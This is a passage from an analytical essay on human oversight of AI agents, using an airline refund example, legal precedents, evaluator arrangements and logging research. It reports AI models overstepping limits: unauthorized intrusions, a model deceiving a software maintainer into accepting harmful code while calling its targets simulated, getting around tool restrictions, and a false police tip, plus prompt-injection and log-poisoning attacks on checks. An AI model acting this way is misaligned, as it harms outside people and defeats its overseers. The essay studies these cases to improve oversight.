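A court would probably count the engineer's knowledge against the airline, since a reasonable company would have passed the warning on. But knowledge prevents a bad payment only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes three layers of oversight: real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers study many cases to retrain or redesign the system, and compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. At the airline, these might be the supervisor, the engineer and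 a compliance officer, and they need to know different things. The engineer should know how often the agent accepts forgeries, while the supervisor needs to know that a letterhead doesn't prove a certificate is genuine, and how to check the certificate with the hospital.

The supervisor and the company can divide the work, but under Sterz and colleagues' account of moral responsibility, both can be responsible for the same risk.

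Medical law and company law both have long experience with people who approve things they only partly understand.

### What a doctor must tell a patient

Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. There was a 9 to 10 percent chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this, because serious injury was very unlikely and she thought that women told about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, depriving the baby of oxygen, and the child has cerebral palsy.

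In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the mother. Courts had previously asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet about the risk. The new rule requires doctors to take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges added that a risk's percentage alone does not determine whether it is material, and that a doctor does not fulfill the duty by bombarding a patient with technical information or collecting a signature.

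Much of this applies to the "approve" button. Just as a patient can give informed consent without knowing pharmacology, the supervisor can give informed approval without an account of the agent's internal activity. But she does need the facts that might change her decision, such as that nobody has verified the certificate. Showing her forty lines of tool calls above a button is unlikely to inform her, much like giving a patient a consent form that nobody expects them to read.

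The analogy fails in two ways, though. A patient decides mainly about her own body and may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none, but the supervisor decides about other people's money and data, so she has to decide well as well as be informed. A patient also hears about the risks from a doctor with a professional duty to be candid, whereas the agent usually writes the request that the supervisor reads. If the agent has misread the certificate, the request will probably repeat the mistake. The airline could reduce this problem by having separate software attach the booking, the payment history and any known weakness of the agent to each request.

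### What directors must find out

On September 20, 1980, the board of Trans Union, a Chicago company, met for about two hours and agreed to sell the company for $55 a share. The directors relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who had proposed the price. They had no valuation of the company and had not read the merger agreement. Van Gorkom had not read it either when he signed it that evening at a party for the opening of the opera season.

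In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that directors who had approved the sale of their company were grossly negligent, even though the sale price was far above the market price of about 38 dollars a share. Delaware courts normally refuse to second-guess business decisions, but that protection covers only directors who inform themselves of the material information reasonably available before deciding. The court judged how the directors had reached their decision, so it did not need to find that selling was a mistake.

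Directors need not discover everything themselves. Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, its officers and employees, and outside experts. For an outside expert, they must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. Van Gorkom's talk did not qualify because he knew too little about the deal himself, and the court required "good faith, not blind, reliance". In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the court listed ways shareholders can overcome this protection, including by showing that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

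Delaware law is a better model than *Montgomery* for a standing permission or a release. The manager who lets the agent pay refunds for a month is acting for others, has time to prepare, and can ask her engineers for test results. If she reads the results and asks what they leave out, her reliance on the engineers is roughly the kind Delaware protects. If she approves after watching only a sales demonstration, she has prepared about as little as the Trans Union board did.

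Delaware law on directors is a poor model for approving single actions, because a board sells its company once, while a supervisor may approve hundreds of payments a day. It is also more lenient than a standard for overseers should be. The standard is gross negligence, and since 1986 the state has let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness. Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, whereas an agent's mistakes often hurt outsiders, whose claims would fall under the stricter rules of ordinary negligence. Finally, the statute protects reliance on people, so a manager who relies on the agent's own assurance that a refund is proper has not consulted an expert under the statute, but a manager who relies on the engineer who tested the agent has.

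### Four conditions and Article 14

Neither case addresses whether the person approving could have done anything useful with the information. Sterz and colleagues include this in their four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job.

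An employer can easily undermine these conditions by accident. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander takes away the supervisor's self-control. If the airline pays her a bonus for closing requests quickly, that can undermine her intentions, because she loses money each time she stops to investigate a payment. Accountability can also weaken oversight. If she has to file a report when she overrules the agent but not when she agrees with it, she may let a doubtful payment through to avoid the paperwork.

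Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns similar ideas into law for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimizing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
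- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The first requirement mostly calls for predictive knowledge, along with some knowledge of bounds. Interpreting an output correctly is closer to explaining it, but an overseer can know what a risk score means without knowing what caused it in a given case. The article does not require the overseer to be able to trace the cause of every output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

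These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. That year the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind anyone. It would probably never cover the refund agent, since airline refunds are not on the high-risk list.

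### Approval as signal detection

Engineers developed signal detection theory to describe how well radar operators pick out aircraft from noise, and it also fits an approver's work. A bad request is the signal. Rejecting a bad request is a hit, approving one is a miss, and rejecting a good request is a false alarm.

Suppose she reviews 1,000 proposed refunds, 10 of which are bad. She rejects 8 of the bad ones and 50 of the 990 good ones. Her hit rate *H* is 0.80 and her false alarm rate *F* is about 0.05. The theory combines these into a measure of how well she tells good from bad:

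*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) ≈ 0.84 + 1.64 = 2.48,

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who could not tell them apart at all would score zero.

Her overall approval rate is 94 percent. A colleague who rejected 58 requests at random, without reading any, would have the same rate and would most likely catch none of the bad ones. An approval rate therefore cannot show whether a reviewer is paying attention.

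Now suppose her employer complains about the delays, and she becomes more lenient without getting worse at telling bad refunds from good ones. If her false alarms fall to 1 percent and *d*′ stays the same, her hit rate drops to about 56 percent, so she misses four or five bad refunds instead of two.

How suspicious she ought to be depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the chance that a request is bad, she should stop it when

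*p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

If approving a bad payment loses 200 dollars and needlessly holding up a good one loses 5 dollars, she should stop any request with more than about a 2.4 percent chance of being bad. A far smaller chance would be enough to stop an email that might reveal a passenger's passport details.

### How often people approve, and what they catch

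Some of the best figures on approvals come from software development, where agents ask permission before they run commands or change files. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93 percent of these requests. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention.

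The 93 percent figure does not show how many requests deserved approval. Anthropic built software to take over some of these decisions and published its rates for both kinds of error. The software blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

For people, the clearest measurements come from medicine, where researchers can plant errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82 to 45 percent. A 2025 trial in Pakistan gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six cases. Doctors given advice with deliberate errors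 in three of the cases scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those given sound advice, though all had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. These doctors were judging diagnoses, not an agent's requests, so the numbers may not carry over to an airline. They do show that expertise and training protect against bad advice less than an overseer might hope.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

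Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of searching for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is most likely with systems that work well. When an agent is nearly always right, it is rational to focus on other things, and a long run without trouble can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A system's output can also act as an anchor, drawing attention to whatever supports it. For example, a supervisor who reads "certificate verified" will tend to notice the letterhead and overlook the doctor's misspelled name.

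Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, and it can affect even a person who does not trust the system. A supervisor who spends two minutes on each request gets through 240 in an eight-hour day. If one request in 10,000 is for a wrong payment, she will see one about every 42 working days. People often miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that people in an experiment modeled on airport baggage screening missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

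In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes they had learned the system makes, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Both approaches depend on predictive knowledge, which reviewers use to decide where to look.

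The obvious remedy is to send people fewer requests, for instance by sorting actions into tiers and asking only about the risky ones. Sterz and colleagues describe a more precise version, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The system proceeds alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. In some tasks, this made people and the system together more accurate.

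A supervisor can also form her own view before she sees the agent's. This partly counters anchoring, but it takes longer and people like it less. Airports use another method, which is to project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. The airline could similarly mix forged requests into the supervisor's queue. Bad requests would then be less rare, and the airline could measure how often she catches them, which it can't learn from a log of approvals.

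### When to rely on someone else's knowledge

Even an attentive supervisor cannot test the model inside the agent. The airline has to rely on what its supplier says, and the supplier relies on what the model's developer says, much as a commander relies on a legal review of a weapon. This reliance seems justified when the person relied on is competent, has had access to the relevant evidence, is independent of those with a stake in the answer, and is free to report bad news.

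A report that fails one of these conditions may still be worth reading. The supplier's own engineers know the refund agent better than anyone, but they want the airline to buy it. An outside auditor who saw only a demonstration may be wholly independent and still have missed the forged certificates. If the auditor's contract lets the supplier suppress bad results, a favorable report shows only that the supplier was willing to release it.

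Competence is hard to judge in a young field. Delaware's directors can rely on an accountant because accounting has standards, and people can recognize a bad audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI has nothing comparable for loss of control, in which AI systems escape or undermine human control. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to do this, and companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could check. She therefore wants companies to publish the evidence as well as evaluators' verdicts. If she is right, a verdict based on secret evidence deserves less weight in AI than it would in accounting, however competent the evaluator is.

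Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too little. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

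### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners regulators station inside banks.

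METR's competence is not much in doubt, since it has measured models' abilities for years and had already led a pilot assessment at four companies, including Anthropic. It also has the best access of any evaluator discussed here. Critics question its independence most strongly. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Auditing rules would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest. The comparison with banks also makes METR look more independent than it is, because a bank cannot make its examiners leave.

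The first results came on November 5, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The second judgment shows that METR was free to publish bad news.

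However, readers cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that they rested on redacted material. It adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by contrast, almost no redaction had mattered to the conclusions. The deeper access in October produced findings that outsiders are less able to verify, which is the situation that worries Cotra.

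Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a second evaluation arrangement, in addition to the one with METR. Under it, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least 1 billion dollars over five years. Anthropic is paying for the work, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the company concedes pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also maintains, rightly, that evaluators do not reduce its responsibility for its models. This matches the Delaware rule that an expert's advice supports the directors' decision but does not replace it.

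### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower than those at Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say the program falls far short of the promise.

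The best-documented terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Its staff will see selected tests, many transcripts and the raw reasoning of a few models. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce warns that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

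| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
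| Further limits on publication | No company veto | Statements by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent support | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce is more independent than Accenture because it accepts no payment beyond computing, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part. Goodfire is the least independent, because it will analyze the inside of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but that is different from giving outsiders a reason to believe they are safe.

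Apollo Research's first argument for working inside companies was that some of the worst risks arise before release, so the ban on publishing results about internal models matters more than it may seem. The restriction on employees' statements could also hide a problem if the only evidence for it is what a worried engineer said. Transluce and Apollo Research both kept the right to explain publicly how such limits affected their conclusions, which lets readers know whether they found no problems or were unable to look for them.

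The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so it will have the evidence when it relies on Transluce, as a board should. An airline choosing an agent built on an OpenAI model will have only the public version, which will not cover refunds. The airline still depends on its own engineer to warn it about the forged certificates, and on someone to pass that warning to the supervisor.

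## Knowledge gained after the fact

Three weeks after the supervisor approved the $180 refund, the hospital tells the airline that it never issued the medical certificate. The money is gone, but the airline can still use this information to look for other forgeries, fix the agent, and decide who should be held responsible for the loss and whether the agent may keep paying refunds. These tasks require different knowledge, and some can wait much longer than others.

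### Four uses of later knowledge

An overseer can notice that something has gone wrong by comparing events with a forecast, even without an explanation. If the airline expects ten wrong payments a month and its staff find 16, the difference may still be chance, since a count at least that high turns up about one month in 20. If they find 25, a count that high would turn up by chance only about one month in 20,000, and the manager would know that the agent, the customers or a poor forecast was to blame, but not which.

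Noticing a problem is also the most urgent use of this knowledge, because losses continue until someone notices. Suppose the agent starts paying 1,000 forged claims a month, or about 6,700 dollars a day. The airline's payment system holds refunds for two days, during which they can be cancelled. If the airline notices within two days, it loses nothing. If it notices after a month, the agent has issued 200,000 dollars in refunds, and the airline can cancel only the last 13,000 or so.

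The manager can suspend payments on medical certificates as a temporary repair without knowing the cause of the failure. A lasting repair usually needs explanatory knowledge. If the agent accepts certificates because of the hospital letterhead, a program that checks each certificate with the hospital should solve the problem, while a longer prompt about honesty probably won't. The manager also needs a new forecast after the repair, because the old failure rate applied to the agent before it was changed.

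Responsibility depends on what each person knew and did before the payment, including what the law would treat them as knowing. Assigning it can take years. In England, for example, an injured person usually has three years to start a claim. The inquiry can wait that long only if someone preserves the evidence. If the airline has deleted the engineer's notes on letterheads, investigators may never establish who should have warned the supervisor.

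The agent's login expires after seven days, but an investigation may take a month, so the manager must often decide whether to renew the permission before she knows the cause. She needs a forecast and a set of limits for the coming week. If she cannot yet explain the forged certificate, she can renew the permission for everything except requests with certificates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for making such decisions routine. It accepts that testing before release is necessary but says control should rest mainly on staged deployment, live measurements, incident handling and "recurrent authorization".

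### Approving an act after it has happened

In agency law, an "agent" is a person who acts for another. When someone acts for another person without authority, the other person can later ratify the act, which then binds them as if they had authorized it beforehand.

Suppose a clerk at the airline, who has no authority to settle complaints, promises a stranded tour group 5,000 dollars. His manager sees a note that he has "resolved the group complaint," assumes he offered meal vouchers, and writes back to approve it. Her approval does not bind the airline under section 4.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of this area of US law. A ratification is not binding if the person giving it did not know the material facts and did not realize that she was missing them.

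The second condition matters because if the manager knew that she hadn't read the file and approved anyway, she chose to take the risk. The Restatement's commentary adds that a court may reach the same conclusion if she didn't investigate despite knowing facts that would have led a reasonable person to do so.

An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because the commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A court might therefore hold the airline to its software's promises without considering ratification. The rule is still a useful guide to what late approval is worth. If the manager signs a statement each month approving everything the refund agent did, knowing that she has not seen the 100,000 requests, her signature is evidence that she accepted a risk, but not that she found the payments proper.

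A person cannot ratify the convenient parts of a transaction and reject the rest. Ratification can also come too late, for example after the other side has withdrawn. It determines only whether the act binds the person who approves it, not whether anyone had a good reason to allow it.

### Reasons given at the time

US administrative law is stricter about reasons offered after a decision. In the early 1940s the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let the managers of a utility holding company benefit from shares they had bought while the company was reorganizing. The commission based its order on court decisions about the duties of managers. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the order. The commission's lawyers had offered a better argument, drawn from the commission's experience with reorganizations, but the Court refused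 to consider it because the commission had not relied on that argument when it made the order.

The commission then decided the case again, reached the same result, and this time gave the better reasons. The Court upheld that order in 1947. Under the Chenery rule, a court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. An agency that later thinks of better reasons can make a new decision, which takes effect from then on.

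The Court applied the rule again in 2020 to the ending of DACA, a program that deferred deportation for people brought to the United States as children. The acting head of Homeland Security had ended the program in 2017. Nine months later, her successor defended that choice with further reasons but made no new decision. The Court refused to consider the reasons that were new.

Chenery does not apply to airlines. In a negligence case, the jury asks what a reasonable person would have done, so a manager can defend her precautions with reasons she didn't think of at the time. But an overseer would do well to follow the Chenery rule when reviewing her own decisions, because she can later find a respectable reason for almost any decision. Suppose she let the agent pay on certificates in March because the sales demonstration went well, and discovered in June that forgeries are rare. She can renew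 the permission on that ground, but it doesn't make her March decision careful.

The agent's reasons are also hard to establish afterward. Suppose the log from March shows that the agent opened the booking, read the certificate and paid 180 dollars. In April an engineer asks the agent why. It has no memory of the request beyond what the engineer gives it, so it reads the log much as an outsider would and infers a likely reason. Notes the agent wrote while it worked are better evidence because the outcome cannot have influenced them, but they may not reflect its actual reasons either.

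Incident reports differ in how much of the original record they show. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the model's reasoning, unlike the report that METR wrote with Redwood Research. Anyone who reads only OpenAI's report must accept the company's interpretation of what the model was doing.

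### What a log must contain

A log can be long and still omit what an investigator needs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this by replaying old recordings of agents through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against rules about order and time. They wrote five general rules, each requiring some kind of permission before a risky action. For payments, the rule is roughly

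□ ∀*p*: pay(*p*) → ◆ approved(*p*),

where □ means "at every moment" and ◆ means "at some earlier moment". Every payment must follow an approval.

Most of the recordings came from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which outsiders plant instructions in material the agent reads. The rules caught 70.1 percent of the successful attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs. In the banking tasks they caught 97.4 percent of attacks and flagged 79.2 percent of harmless runs, which would make them useless for blocking payments. This happened because none of the 6,899 recorded runs contained an approval, so the rule about payments had to flag every payment.

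Better record-keeping alone would not have fixed this. In AgentDojo, a user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so no one has a chance to approve anything. Tau-bench, the customer-service test, tells agents to get the user's confirmation before they change a record. Kekatos and colleagues found clear permission before the change in 52.5 percent of its 1,980 recordings. An airline that wants approvals in its log must therefore first add a step where someone approves actions.

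The researchers also tried a rule based on where information came from, which flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. This cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44 to 24 percent, while the share of attacks caught fell only from 79.2 to 70 percent. But an attacker can write to the log too. When the researchers planted one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker, the check accepted 94 percent of the transfers it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to count a payee as known only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line never worked against this version, which caught as many attacks as before. On recordings without the planted line, the two versions gave identical results, so an airline that tested its checks only on such recordings could not tell the weak version from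 the strong one.

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event. For the forged certificate, the entries might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | March 12, 2:03 p.m. |
| Actor | Refund agent |
| Tool | Payment system |
| Action | Pay 180 dollars |
| Object | The customer's booking |
| Recipient | The card that paid for the ticket |
| Source | Certificate attached to the customer's email |
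| Approval | Number of the supervisor's approval |
| Session | Number of the conversation |
| State before | 0 of 500 dollars refunded |
| State after | 180 of 500 dollars refunded |
| Trust domain | Outside the airline |

The last entry would have been useful to the supervisor, since it marks the certificate as something a stranger sent.

These fields let an investigator reconstruct what the agent did. To find out why, an engineer has to rerun the request with one thing changed. This requires the whole context *c*, including that day's policy and every tool result, and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have retired. At 100 kilobytes per request, a month of contexts takes up only about 10 gigabytes, so storing them would be easier for the airline than protecting the thousands of medical certificates they contain.

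The study measured only whether a rule would have flagged old recordings, not how a live agent would respond to being blocked. In R-Judge, a third collection, the rules caught only 23.6 percent of the unsafe records, because most of the harm lay in the meaning of what the agent wrote, which a log of events doesn't capture. For example, an email that misleads a passenger looks like any other email in a list of actions.

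### Duties to log, explain and report

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is enough for repairs and renewals, but much shorter than the three years an injured person has to sue in England. For remote biometric identification, the log must cover when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

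Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision that a deployer made by relying on a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A bank could probably explain a rejected loan using a good log and its lending policy, without knowing what happened inside the model.

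The logging duties take effect on the same postponed dates as Article 14. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which is a poor assumption for agents. Logs are one way an airline or regulator can discover that the risks have changed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. Both laws concern severe events, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model, so they would not cover a forged refund.

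Nobody should expect an explanation of an incident within 72 hours. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one that its security team detected on July 28, 2026, after noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems. A week later, on August 4, AISI published its account of what had happened. Its investigation of why the model had behaved that way appeared on October 23, almost three months after the discovery. A short deadline is therefore suited to warning others and preserving evidence. It does not address slow detection, because the time starts when the developer learns of the incident.

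### Replaying an incident with changed facts

The incident occurred while AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it tried to deceive the maintainer of a real software project into accepting harmful code, but no harm resulted.

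In its written reasoning, the model often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If that belief caused the attacks, the model should attack less when told that the people are real. The investigators built simulated copies of the exercise and varied the facts. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

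*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The model argued that the people were simulated, but the researchers judged these arguments invalid. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

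This applies the counterfactual test to an incident, and it counts heavily against the model's stated reason without completely refuting it. The copies were themselves simulations, because nobody could responsibly repeat the attack on a real person, and a model that reads "this person is real" may not believe it. The direct questions reduce that doubt, but a model can answer a question on one basis and act on another. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a model could excuse almost anything it did in a test.

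Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often mentioned that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to give the newer models similar access.

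### Searching old logs

Investigators can replay only the incidents that someone has found, and finding them can take months. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January.

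Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Claude may share the blind spots of the model it is checking, but no team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts. The airline could use the same two stages on a smaller scale by picking out every refund that relied on a certificate, then having someone check each certificate with the hospital that supposedly issued it.

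Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a separate review of what Claude had done on live websites, sorts the cases into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data, and getting around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

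The best-known case is a false police tip. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, filled in the witness form and claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

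Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company published its account, including the gap in the instructions, 11 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The evidence had been in the log since July, and the explanation came quickly once someone looked, so a faster method of investigating causes would have made almost no difference to the delay.

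### From one incident to the next permission

An explanation of one incident changes what a reasonable overseer should foresee in her next decision. Before July, AISI had not told its test models to avoid deceiving people outside the exercise because, in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. AISI also admitted that it had not expected behavior this extensive or severe. It acknowledged that a faulty setup had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive attempts.

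Those statements may be a fair defense of a decision made in July, but not of the same decision made in November, because by then AISI had stopped giving models open internet access by default in its cyber tests. In September, it had also run simulations to test another company's model, GPT-6 Astra, for the same kind of conduct, and found it more often than in earlier OpenAI models.

How much an overseer learns depends on how broadly she describes the cause. The narrowest lesson from Philadelphia is to keep agents away from police tip forms. A better one is that a ban on "destructive" submissions leaves the model to decide what counts as destructive. The airline's manager could apply that lesson even without any forms, because instructions that prohibit "inappropriate" emails would leave a similar gap. The broadest lesson, that agents sometimes do unexpected things, is true but gives her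 nothing to change.

Developers can also use what they learn to build checks that run before an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October review, Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

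What an overseer learns from an incident can become outdated. If the supplier replaces the refund agent's model, the new one may no longer accept a letterhead as proof that a document is genuine, and it may have some other weakness. The airline should keep the forged certificate and test every new version of the agent with it.

Knowledge gained after the first incident does not help the people it harmed if nobody can reverse the harm. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives. Had a detective acted on it, the police might have questioned an innocent person, and Anthropic's report in October could not have undone that. The airline expects an agent with unrestricted email to reveal travel details to strangers twice a month, so a delay of 72 days would expose about five passengers.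 The airline could warn them, compensate them and restrict the agent's email, but it could not undo the disclosures.

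## Which kinds of knowledge are necessary

An overseer has to decide before any incident how much knowledge is enough, because other people will be harmed if she waits to learn from the first one. Lawyers who review weapons worry about systems that nobody can explain, but several philosophers of medicine think a good record of accuracy is enough. Tight limits on what an AI may do might seem to make it unnecessary either to explain its behavior or to predict it.

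### The case for explanation first

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, put ten questions about weapon reviews in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). One is whether good test results can justify using a system when nobody knows how it reaches its answers. It might be right in the tests for the wrong reasons, then follow the same logic to a disastrous mistake. As an argument, the worry runs:

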